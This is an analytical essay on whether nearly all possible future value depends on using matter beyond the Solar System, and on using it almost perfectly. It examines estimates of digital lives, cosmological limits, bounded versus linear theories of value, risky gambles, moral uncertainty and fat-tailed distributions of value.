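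Newberry treats energy, rather than planets, as the limit. He calculates that the Sun gives out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth. If Earth can support 11 billion people per century, the Solar System could support about 2 × 10¹⁹. He says he then multiplies this by the number of stars in the Milky Way, at least 10¹¹, which would give 2 × 10³⁰ lives per century, but he reports 10²⁵, apparently by mistake. He carries the lower figure through to the affectable universe and arrives at 10⁴⁵ or 10⁴⁶ lives in all. The corrected total is about 10⁵⁰. He describes the paper as a working draft that probably contains errors.

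Digital minds, meaning people or similar beings that exist as computer programs, would raise the numbers much further. Newberry reports Bostrom's estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ lives, which is based on the computing power that a civilisation could run on the energy of the stars it reached. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, puts the total at no less than 10⁸⁵ operations. That leaves 10²⁷ operations for each life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ per second over a century. Arbital uses a smaller figure of 10¹⁶ per second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that need 100 operations a second. Arbital notes that this could be too high, because brains may use their computing power inefficiently, or too low, because imitating a connection may take more than 100 operations a second.

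Newberry estimates the number of digital minds from the power they would need, rather than by counting operations. He assumes that a digital mind needs as much power as a human brain, about 20 watts, and that 1 per cent of starlight goes to such minds. The Solar System could then support about 10²³ of them at once, and the affectable universe could support 10⁵⁴ lives over its whole history.

All the digital figures rely on the assumption, stated in the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, that the morally relevant properties of a brain, such as consciousness, depend on its functional organisation. On this view, a program with the right organisation could be happy or suffer whatever it was running on. If consciousness needs living tissue, the same program could behave exactly like a happy person and feel nothing, and 10⁵⁸ copies of it would add no happiness. Progress in AI doesn't settle the question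 because, as Newberry notes, a machine with general intelligence need not be a person in the moral sense. He therefore treats digital persons as less likely than general AI.

In an expected-value calculation, however, only someone almost certain that machines can't have welfare would use the biological figures. Someone who gives digital welfare a 1 per cent chance would still expect 10⁵⁶ digital lives if Bostrom's other assumptions held.

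### The Solar System's share

Stein-Perlman's argument depends more on a ratio than on a total. If every star can support the same number of good lives, that number cancels out when we compare the Solar System with everything else. The Solar System has one of at least 10²¹ reachable stars, so its share is at most about one part in 10²¹.

Other measures give similar answers. Ord puts the Sun's power output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the combined output of all the stars in the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, so the Solar System produces one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight. The Sun has about one part in 10²² of the total mass. But 98 per cent of all matter is dark matter or thin gas between galaxies, and Ord says we may never be able to use either. If we leave them out, the Sun's share is about one part in 3 × 10²⁰.

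Earth intercepts only about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly one part in 2 × 10²⁹ of the light from all reachable stars.

Reasonable doubts about engineering hardly affect the comparison. Even if Bostrom's lowest count of 10¹⁸ stars is right, the reachable matter outside the Solar System outweighs the matter inside it by a billion billion to one. If nobody ever travels between galaxies, there are still at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. A civilisation that settled only a thousand of them would have 99.9 per cent of its stars outside the Solar System. The premise fails only if people, or machines acting for them, can never settle other stars.

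Earthly Utopia looks even smaller when we compare lives instead of stars, because it would leave most of the Solar System's resources unused. A population of ten billion, each living for a century, would add up to 10¹⁸ lives over ten billion years. Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support 10³⁰ digital lives, a trillion times as many. A society that accepted the ban on using other stars could therefore still forgo almost all the lives the Solar System could support.

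### Energy, temperature and dark energy

A civilisation needs matter to build with and energy to run what it builds, and for digital minds the energy probably matters more. Ord calculates that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Matter that spirals into a black hole turns 5.7 per cent of its mass into light, at least 57 times as much. If engineers could exploit this, the starlight wasted before anyone arrives would be a trivial loss.

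Waiting could increase the amount of computing more than any choice of power source. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to temperature (Landauer's principle), and the universe is cooling. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero today. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will level off at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. In principle, a joule used then could power about 10³⁰ times as much computing as a joule used now. Ord treats this only as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build computers that work at such temperatures, and he notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned the strategy. If even a small part of the gain is available, nearly all the computing that could ever happen would happen more than a trillion years from now, which strengthens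 the case that the near future contributes little to the total.

Those who stay in the Solar System can also gain by waiting for space to cool before computing, so waiting doesn't change the Solar System's share unless the computing has to produce a single answer. Distant galaxies would then have to send their results before expansion cuts them off, while space is still relatively warm. Ord estimates that, in this case, one galaxy computing in the cold 500 billion years from now could do about as much as a billion galaxies that had to send their results early. Separate lives don't have to combine results, so distant galaxies keep their full importance for supporting them.

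Dark energy is the largest uncertainty about how much matter we can reach. Cosmologists describe it by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets *w* at exactly −1, which means dark energy keeps the same density as space expands. Ord wrote in 2021 that the best estimates put *w* within about 10 per cent of −1 but did not rule out other models.

If *w* is between −1 and −⅓, little changes, because the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If *w* is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms. A civilisation would then have less time, but unless the end came very soon, it could still reach far more matter outside the Solar System than inside it.

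If *w* is above −⅓, there is no limit to how far a traveller can go, and the Solar System's share of the reachable stars is effectively zero. Usable resources could still be limited, because Ord expects that most matter would decay before anyone reached the remotest places, leaving stray particles that might take more energy to collect than they could supply.

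## How value must grow with resources for scale to decide

Almost all reachable matter lies outside the Solar System. Whether almost all value does too depends on how value grows as people use more matter well. Stein-Perlman assumes that it grows roughly in proportion. Others think it levels off, in which case his conclusion depends on how soon it does.

### Value as a product of two fractions

On a linear view, we can work out the value of a future region by region. For each region, take its share of all reachable matter and multiply it by how good its use is compared with the best possible use of that matter. An idle region scores 0. Adding up the regions gives the value of the whole future, on a scale where perfect use of everything is worth 1. The sum simplifies to

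*v* = *f* × *q*

where *f* is the fraction of reachable matter that people use, and *q* is the average quality of that use.

Neither fraction can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the smaller of the two. A near-best future, which needs a score of 0.9, must use at least 90 per cent of the matter, with an average quality of at least 0.9. If the two fractions are equal, each has to be about 0.95. A civilisation that fills the reachable universe but does everything only 85 per cent as well as possible falls short, and so does a flawless one that misses a fifth of the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else made extremely good use of the other galaxies.

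Earthly Utopia scores far lower. Even if it used the whole Solar System perfectly, *f* and its score would both be about 10⁻²¹.

Even if life on Earth were a million times better, for the same amount of matter, than anything people could build elsewhere, Earthly Utopia would score only 10⁻¹⁵. Life on Earth would have to be about 10²¹ times better for the score to reach 0.5. Both figures assume that nobody can copy life on Earth, because its value depends on Earth's own history. If people could copy it, the best future would contain a copy around every star, and the score would go back to 10⁻²¹.

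Small changes in how people use distant matter are worth far more than an Earthly Utopia. If people use all of it, raising the average quality from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the score, as much as 10¹⁹ Earthly Utopias would add.

### Adding up regions one at a time

The sum is valid only if each region adds value independently of the others, an assumption called separability. For example, if two flourishing civilisations never meet, each must add as much value as it would if the other didn't exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that, among views on which value has no upper limit, only linear ones are separable at large scales.

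Diminishing returns in everyday life don't count against separability. An extra thousand pounds does less for a rich person than for a poor one, but this is about how much good money does for someone, while separability is about the value of the good itself. A second happy life can be worth as much as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that doubling a civilisation's resources may not exactly double what it can achieve, since larger economies gain from specialisation and trade, but they assume that these effects even out at the largest scales.

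People can still reject separability for moral reasons. Someone who values variety may think the billionth copy of a splendid civilisation adds almost nothing. An average utilitarian, who judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, thinks the value of a new planet depends on how well everyone else is doing.

In practice these views may differ from linear ones less than they seem to. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many non-separable views come to agree with separable ones if there is a large enough population that our choices don't affect. We can see why in the case of average utilitarianism. Suppose this background population has *B* members with average welfare *a*, and we add *n* people with welfare *w*. The average changes by

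*n*(*w* − *a*) / (*B* + *n*)

If *B* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *a*)/*B*, so adding twice as many people makes twice the difference. The average utilitarian then ranks our options in the same way as a critical-level utilitarian, who subtracts *a* from each life's welfare and adds up the results.

Tarsney and Thomas think that real background populations may be large enough for arguments from astronomical scale to work even for people who reject separability. This helps Stein-Perlman, but his argument needs an enormous background population. If that population, *B*, is 10¹¹, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, then adding 10¹³ people already achieves 99 per cent of the change that any number could achieve. For the gain to keep growing up to 10⁴⁵ lives, *B* must be much larger than 10⁴⁵, so it would have to include beings elsewhere in the universe.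 If those beings are happier on average than our descendants would be, every new settlement lowers the average, so scale still decides the matter but counts against settling space.

### Where a ceiling ends the argument

A more direct way to resist Stein-Perlman is to hold that value has a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss such bounded views without choosing a particular formula, but a simple one shows what is at stake:

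*V* = 1 − exp(−*N*/*k*)

Here *N* is the number of star systems that people use well, and *k* is the scale at which value levels off. Each additional *k* star systems closes about 63 per cent of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The table uses 10¹¹ stars for a galaxy and 10²¹ for everything we can reach. It divides each result by the value of using everything well, so the best possible score is always 1.

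| Scale at which value levels off (*k*) | Earthly Utopia | Milky Way used well | Half of reachable matter used well | Needed for a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3 star systems |
| One galaxy | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2.3 galaxies |
| All reachable matter | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.62 | 84% of reachable matter |
| No ceiling (linear view) | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.50 | 90% of reachable matter |

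Stein-Perlman claims both that Earth hardly counts and that greatness depends on *most* of the matter we can reach. The first claim holds for almost any ceiling on value. Earthly Utopia scores below 0.5 once *k* exceeds 1.44 star systems, and only 0.001 if *k* is a thousand. The second claim depends much more on where the ceiling is. If value levels off at the scale of a galaxy, people could make excellent use of three galaxies, waste the other 20 billion and still have a near-best future.

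Even the score of 0.63 is generous, because the Solar System could perhaps support a trillion times as many lives as Earthly Utopia. If we count lives, Earthly Utopia amounts to a trillionth of a star system and scores 10⁻¹². It scores well only if value levels off at about the size of Earthly Utopia itself.

A low ceiling also makes it less important to use matter well. If *k* is one star system and people use matter only a millionth as well as they could, they can still score 0.9 by filling 2.3 million systems. On a linear view, they could never make up for such poor use.

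Value might instead grow forever, but more and more slowly. If it grows with the logarithm of the number of well-used star systems, Earthly Utopia scores about 0.014 and a well-used Milky Way about 0.52, just enough for a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside because they think nearly all the problems of both bounded and linear views apply to them. They also dismiss views on which value grows faster than resources. Someone who held such a view might accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner.

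### A ceiling on the whole universe

We also have to decide what the ceiling applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would most naturally apply to the value of the entire universe, including regions we can't see or reach. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. If so, humanity can change the total value only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so someone who believes in such a ceiling should treat value as linear over the range we can affect.

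How short the stretch has to be depends on the curve. One example is *V* = *N*/(*N* + *k*), which also has a ceiling of 1. If *k* is one star system and the universe is otherwise empty, Earthly Utopia has a value of 0.5. If 10³⁰ star systems elsewhere are already flourishing, Earthly Utopia supplies only about 10⁻²¹ of the value that humanity could add, just as on a linear view.

The exponential formula gives a different result, because value created elsewhere shrinks everything we could add by the same factor. With *k* at one star system, Earthly Utopia still supplies 63 per cent of the most we could contribute. But even that maximum is so small that someone with this view would have to think nothing humanity does could matter. To avoid this, they would have to set *k* near the scale of the value that already exists, which would make the curve nearly straight over our range too. So Moorhouse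 and MacAskill's argument depends on the shape of the curve, but it holds against most of the universal ceilings anyone is likely to defend.

A ceiling on the value of the whole universe also makes our choices depend on places we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that we could greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If wonderful things that happened long ago in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to its ceiling, our help could add almost nothing to its value. It would be absurd to call the help trivial for that reason.

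They also describe a choice between two plans. One has a tiny chance of creating some good lives, and the other has a chance a trillion times greater of creating a trillion times as many. The second seems obviously better. But suppose the second plan would work only if a distant galaxy is already full of good lives, and the first only if that galaxy is empty. Someone who thinks the value of the universe has an upper limit must then, in some cases of this kind, deny that the second plan is better, because its lives would add little value to a universe already near that limit.

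### A ceiling on humanity's contribution

We could avoid these results by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. What happens elsewhere would then be irrelevant, and if the ceiling were low enough, Earthly Utopia could score well.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching at least one. They cite *On the desire to make a difference*, by Greaves, Thomas, Mogensen and MacAskill.

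An invented example shows how the violation happens. Suppose a distant region contains either no good worlds or ten, with equal probability, and nobody here can influence which. Plan A adds ten good worlds in either case. Plan B adds 21 good worlds if the region has none, and one if it has ten.

| | Distant region empty | Distant region has ten good worlds | Score for humanity's contribution (*k* = ten worlds) |
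|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 in total | 20 in total | 0.63 |
| Plan B | 21 in total | 11 in total | 0.49 |

Plan A gives an even chance of 10 or 20 good worlds in the universe, and Plan B gives an even chance of 11 or 21. Anyone who cares only about how good the universe is should prefer Plan B. The difference-making view favours Plan A, because the difference it makes varies less. Greaves and her co-authors developed their objections in a discussion of risk aversion, but Beckstead and Thomas say the objections extend to all bounded views of this kind.

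The finding supports Stein-Perlman's view but doesn't settle the matter, because some people care about what humanity makes of its own future much as parents care about their own children. They may accept Plan A and deny that this concern was ever about the total value of the universe.

### Suffering under a ceiling

Large futures will probably contain some bad things as well as good ones. A bounded view can combine them in two ways. Separate summing applies the ceiling to the goods and to the bads, and then subtracts one result from the other. Joint summing subtracts the bads from the goods first, and applies the ceiling to what is left. With *g* units of goods and *b* units of bads, the two formulas are

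separate: *V*(*g*) − *V*(*b*)

joint: *V*(*g* − *b*)

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of goods and one of bads with a future that has five units of goods and no bads. If *k* is three units, separate summing gives the mixed future a value of 0.68 and the pure one 0.81. Joint summing raises the mixed future to 0.95 and leaves the pure one at 0.81. The ranking changes because, under separate summing, goods beyond the first few add little, while the first unit of bads counts almost in full.

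On an astronomical scale, separate summing becomes extremely demanding. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² stars that Moorhouse and MacAskill count as reachable, and one part in 10²² of what it does is bad, which is one star system's worth of bads. If *k* is one star system, the goods score almost exactly 1, the bads subtract 0.63, and the future scores 0.37, too little to be mostly-great. If the world's wealth today is 400 trillion dollars, the same fraction of it is about four millionths of a cent.

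The score falls further if suffering weighs more than happiness. MacAskill tentatively gives suffering four to ten times the weight. At four times, the single bad star system counts as four, and the future's score falls to 0.02.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people who sum separately are "fussy", meaning that they regard very few likely futures as mostly-great. But this doesn't support Stein-Perlman's view of Earthly Utopia. People who sum separately would give an Earthly Utopia with no serious suffering a score of 0.63, and a magnificent civilisation that fills the reachable universe but has one miserable star system a score of 0.37. They might therefore welcome a ban on using distant resources. They would agree with Stein-Perlman that a great deal depends on distant matter, but they would see more to lose than to gain from using it. Using it superbly would raise the score from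 0.63 to about 1, while filling it with misery would push the score below zero.

This version of the view also limits how much bads can count. Once a world contains enough suffering to be near that limit, more suffering makes almost no difference, so any amount of it would be worth adding for a few more good things. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this clearly wrong. They think separate summing is more plausible without a limit on bads, but then enough suffering can outweigh any amount of happiness, and large futures become even more dangerous.

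Under joint summing, a small utopia can still score well despite some suffering. It is the only kind of bounded view that Moorhouse and MacAskill think probably makes a mostly-great future easy to reach. Their main objection is what they call scale-tipping. Suppose *M* units of goods exactly outweigh one unit of bads, and a future contains a million galaxies of bads and *M* million galaxies of goods. That future is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the balance slightly positive, and because one such utopia is enough to come near the ceiling, the whole future becomes mostly-great. It seems incredible that one star system could make so much difference to a future with a million galaxies of suffering.

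A defender could reply that this merely applies the original judgement that one utopia contains most of what is worth having. But people usually make that judgement about a utopia on its own, and few would make it about one surrounded by a million galaxies of suffering.

Joint summing without a floor can also favour extinction. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. If those were the only two possibilities, extinction would be better whenever the chance of the worst exceeded about 1 in 10,000.

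### Long odds on a vast future

Linear views hold that value keeps growing in proportion to resources. The main objection to them is that a large enough future can then outweigh any guaranteed good, however small the chance of reaching it.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with a story about a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he dies that night.

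They show that there are only three ways to respond. *Reckless* theories recommend giving up any guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. *Timid* theories sometimes reject a slightly lower chance of a larger prize, however large that prize is. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Ranking gambles by expected value leads to recklessness if value has no ceiling and to timidity if it does.

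The devil can offer only so much, because the reachable universe is finite. Starting from one well-used star system, 21 tenfold increases are enough to reach all 10²¹ systems. Accepting every exchange would hardly be reckless, because if each one lowers the chance of success by 0.1 per cent, the chance at the end is still 97.9 per cent.

A harsher devil would halve the chance each time. After 21 exchanges, we would have about one chance in two million of using everything well, and would otherwise get nothing. On a linear view, each exchange multiplies the expected value by five, so someone who maximizes expected value accepts them all. Some people who dislike risk would too. Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows a cautious person to weight an unlikely prize by less than its probability. Someone who weighted the prize by the square of its probability would still value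 the final gamble about 200 million times as much as one certain star system.

With a ceiling at *k* equal to one star system, a person would refuse the harsh devil's first offer, as most of us probably would. But they would also refuse the gentle devil's second offer, preferring a 99.9 per cent chance of ten flourishing star systems to a 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred.

Timidity leads to other surprising choices. Suppose a fair coin gives a person ten billion extra years of happy life on heads and a short period of misery on tails, and the ten billion years would bring them very close to the ceiling on value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a timid person could refuse to increase the prize for heads to 10⁸⁰ years if it meant one more second of misery on tails.

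A ceiling on value also doesn't prevent people from betting on long odds. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the inhabitants of a utopia have good evidence that their history was splendid, but they can't rule out that their ancestors faked the records to hide a terrible past. They can either help everyone now alive or choose an option that helps a few people only if the records are fake. If the records are accurate, the world is already near its ceiling, and helping everyone adds almost nothing. A timid theory may therefore recommend betting that the records are fake.

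Recklessness has deeper problems when there is no limit to the possible prizes. The St Petersburg gamble gives a one-half chance of 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8 and so on for ever. Its expected value is infinite, but every possible prize is finite, so a reckless person would trade any prize they had won for another turn. They would also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good.

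This could undermine Stein-Perlman's claim on its own assumptions, because people who hold a linear view might have to care almost entirely about the chance of achieving something infinite, and hardly at all about how well they use a finite quantity of matter. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that pursuing either aim may involve much the same actions for now, since a flourishing civilisation would be better placed to find an infinite good if one exists. But the aims could eventually conflict, as a civilisation that was nearly certain no infinite good was possible might still spend almost everything looking for one and never build the utopia it could have had.

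One way to try to keep linear values without accepting the gambles is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas reply that any threshold leads to arbitrary choices. People would still accept an extreme gamble at a probability just above the threshold, but at an almost identical probability just below it, they would refuse to give up even one life for a chance of 10⁸⁰ lives.

Another way is to accept that a wild gamble is better than a certain utopia but still think that taking the gamble is wrong. Because greatness depends on expected value, people who think this may have to say that nobody should choose some great uses of superintelligence.

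### Being unsure which view is right

Few people are certain whether value has a ceiling, so it seems natural to average the views, weighting each by its probability. In the illustration where common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on a linear one, its average score is 0.53 if each view has a one-third chance of being true.

This average assumes that all three views assign the same importance to the difference between extinction and a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is implausible, because it makes the weight of the linear view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this method, anyone who learned this should have cut the linear view's weight in choices on a familiar scale to less than a billionth of what it had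 been, even though the discovery meant that more was at stake and the linear view gives scale the most importance.

They also consider matching the views in pairs. The linear view and the bounded view without a floor treat suffering the same way, so we can assume they agree about how bad it is. The two bounded views treat happiness the same way, so we can assume they agree about how good it is. Together, these assumptions put all three views on one scale.

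The choice of method can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one:

| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious policy | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

If we apply the simple average to their illustrative figures, the cautious policy is worth about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −330, far worse than extinction. If we match the views in pairs, the same figures give about 170 for the cautious policy and 1,700 for the ambitious one. When they instead equalise how widely each view's values vary across possible outcomes, the cautious policy comes out slightly ahead.

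Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which method is right, but they think that on the most plausible ones, the linear view gives more weight than the bounded views to the difference between extinction and the best future. Linear values would therefore have more influence than their probability alone would give them, at least when every option is better than extinction.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. Suppose a person treats uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty, ranks options by expected utility, and prefers an option whenever every ethical view they take seriously favors it. If even one of those views is reckless, the person must be reckless too, however unlikely they think that view is. Linear values could therefore dominate the decisions of people who don't believe in them.

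Beckstead and Thomas recognise that the result may instead be a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty. One alternative is to act on whichever moral theory seems most likely to be true. Someone who gave a 60 per cent chance to a view on which value has a ceiling at about the level of Earthly Utopia, and 40 per cent to a linear view, could then prefer Earthly Utopia to any long-odds gamble on the rest of the universe.

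## Why the matter must also be used almost perfectly

On a linear view, a future's value is the share of matter used multiplied by the quality of its use, so a civilisation could settle every galaxy within reach and still lose nearly all the possible value. Stein-Perlman writes that a final use of superintelligence, which closes off most other possible futures, is great only if people specify almost perfectly what the superintelligence should do or how it should choose. He adds that a great future presumably needs a plan that would seem radical today, partly because what sounds normal to us is unlikely to be optimal. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a fuller argument for such a high standard, that the best uses of matter are probably far better than merely good ones.

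### What a fat tail would mean

They claim that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve, and they can be many times larger than a typical case. Wealth is fat-tailed, unlike height. A few people own many thousands of times as much as most others, but nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

Suppose we could score every use that people are likely to make of a star. If the scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a use at the 99.99th percentile would score 8.7, and about 74 per cent of likely uses would score at least half of that. Now suppose the scores were lognormal instead, so that their natural logarithms followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A use at the 99.99th percentile would then be 41 times as good as the median use, and only about one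 use in 800 would be at least half as good as that. A civilisation that chose at random among likely uses would achieve, on average, about 4 per cent of the value of the 99.99th-percentile use.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the true distribution is probably more like the lognormal one. They argue that, on a linear view, some single arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of simple bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. People could use matter in an astronomical number of ways, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the vast majority are worth essentially nothing.

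That suspicion is probably correct, but it doesn't support the argument much. Most possible arrangements of matter are rubble, and nobody will choose among them at random. The argument depends on how value varies among the uses people are likely to choose, and many of those people will be trying to make something good.

### Evidence from people

Fat tails are common in human affairs. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers, and they cite Ord's work on global health for the claim that some health interventions do far more good for their cost than most. This is weak evidence about how best to use distant stars. Health programmes mostly provide one kind of benefit, longer and healthier lives, at costs that vary widely with things like drug prices and which diseases are common. A civilisation with mature technology might know the most efficient way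 to produce every good, but it would still need to know how much better some goods are than others, which the costs of health programmes don't show.

Evidence about the goods themselves is harder to find, and most of it concerns the intensity of experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said that a person could give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. If five seconds of that bliss were worth ten years, each second would be about 60 million times as valuable as a second of the life given up. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that both men were probably exaggerating, but that the experiences must still have been extraordinary.

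In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. To test this, they ran a pilot survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept 97 of 110 responses after removing likely bots. Respondents recalled their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, scored them from 0 to 10, and said how many times as intense the strongest was as the second strongest. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain.

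Six or seven doublings make a factor of a hundred, so only a few more steps of that size would reach the proposed range. But nobody measured those steps, and the gap at the top of a ranking is often wider than the gaps lower down. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, drawn from either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution. The lognormal version fitted the answers better. However, they rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the simulation tests the shape of the distribution and can't confirm that the ratios are large.

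More than 85 per cent of respondents gave a larger ratio than their own scores implied. For example, someone might score two experiences 10 and 8, then call the first twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze their strongest experiences into the top of the scale. Alternatively, people may have no stable way of comparing feelings by ratio and settle on a round number such as two. Qualia Research Institute's *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* makes a similar case to Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's from a pilot study, personal accounts and pain-scale designers' descriptions of their scales. Because the institute's leaders approved Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's survey, the two works aren't independent evidence.

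Even a perfect survey would cover only human brains. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss the possibility that evolution kept human feelings within narrow limits, because intense feelings use energy and animals need feelings only strong enough to make them act. Designers of new minds could ignore those limits, so the best experiences might be far better than any human has had. But if a more intense experience took proportionally more computing, it would give no more value per unit of energy than a mild one. We have almost no evidence about whether more intense experiences would give more value per unit of energy.

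Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument holds despite this uncertainty. They say that if we even suspect the distribution is fat-tailed, then the distribution we should expect, averaged over the possibilities, is fat-tailed too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one, and a 10 per cent chance that it is a thousand times as good. On average it is about 100 times as good, so finding it would be extremely valuable. But a typical civilisation would still have a 90 per cent chance of achieving half the value it could have had, and would achieve 45 per cent on average, so it doesn't follow that it would probably lose most of that value.

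### A product of five factors

A society can also fall short because one serious flaw removes most of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a world of happy, free people who are all clones, and another whose people are happy and diverse but have no freedom. To model this, they multiply a future's scores on several factors instead of adding them. With scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021. Many small flaws can do similar damage. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, notes that ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35.

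In their main example, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean value is ½ to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034. One at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat here as the best feasible future, is worth 0.48.

They don't calculate how likely a future is to reach half of that top value, but we can work it out from the model. The chance that the product is at least *x* is

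1 − *x*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = ln(1/*x*)

Half of 0.48 is 0.24, and the chance of reaching that is about 1.5 per cent. Elsewhere in the essay, however, a best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile. In this model such a future is worth 0.64, and the chance of reaching half of that is about 0.6 per cent. The change matters a little for terminology, because the essay suggests calling a moral view fussy if it gives mostly-great futures a chance of less than 1 per cent, and only the second figure is below that.

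The number of factors is a guess. With ten factors, the mean drops to 0.001, but the 99.99th percentile also drops, to 0.11, because hardly any future does well on all ten. An average future would then have about 0.9 per cent of the value of a best feasible one, compared with 5 per cent with five factors.

### How much depends on multiplying

The even spread from 0 to 1 is also a guess, and it suits a society that isn't trying to do well. If people carefully kept all five factors above 0.9, the product would stay above 0.59, and every future would be mostly-great.

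The factors may not be independent either. A society that thinks carefully about how to treat digital minds will probably think carefully about freedom and diversity too. And perhaps we should average the factors instead of multiplying them, so that great happiness can partly make up for a lack of variety. The table shows how much these changes matter. Each row has five factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile.

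| How the factors behave | Average future | Best feasible future | Chance of reaching half the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Always equal to one another, multiplied | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

Mostly-great futures remain a small minority even if the factors are perfectly correlated, but they become more likely than not if the factors are averaged instead of multiplied. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication with the example of a person who has everything except good health, and suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. They suggest that this person's wellbeing might be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone whose life is going well in every way. Even if so, a typical life is still worth a good deal, so the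 example shows that one flaw can greatly reduce the value of everything else, but not that it can reduce it nearly to zero.

A more serious problem is that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never score a future as worse than extinction. A civilisation could spread intense suffering through thousands of galaxies and still get a positive score. Letting every factor run from −1 to 1 doesn't solve this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A society that tortured its prisoners and enslaved its digital minds could score higher than one that did only one of these things.

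It makes more sense to let just one factor, such as the average quality of experience, be negative. But then improving the other factors can make the future worse. If most lives are miserable, doubling the number of lives doubles the misery. Someone who thinks this is likely has good reason to improve how people use matter before helping them reach more of it.

### Rival candidates for the best use

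If the best use of matter is far better than the alternatives, people have to know what it is. Moral views that give similar advice today could disagree almost completely about what that use is.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with three accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists think a person's wellbeing depends only on good and bad conscious experiences. On an objective-list view, it also depends on goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Preference-satisfactionists think it consists in getting what one wants. At present, money, education and health usually make people better off on all three accounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the accounts to curves that pass through the same few points and then diverge.

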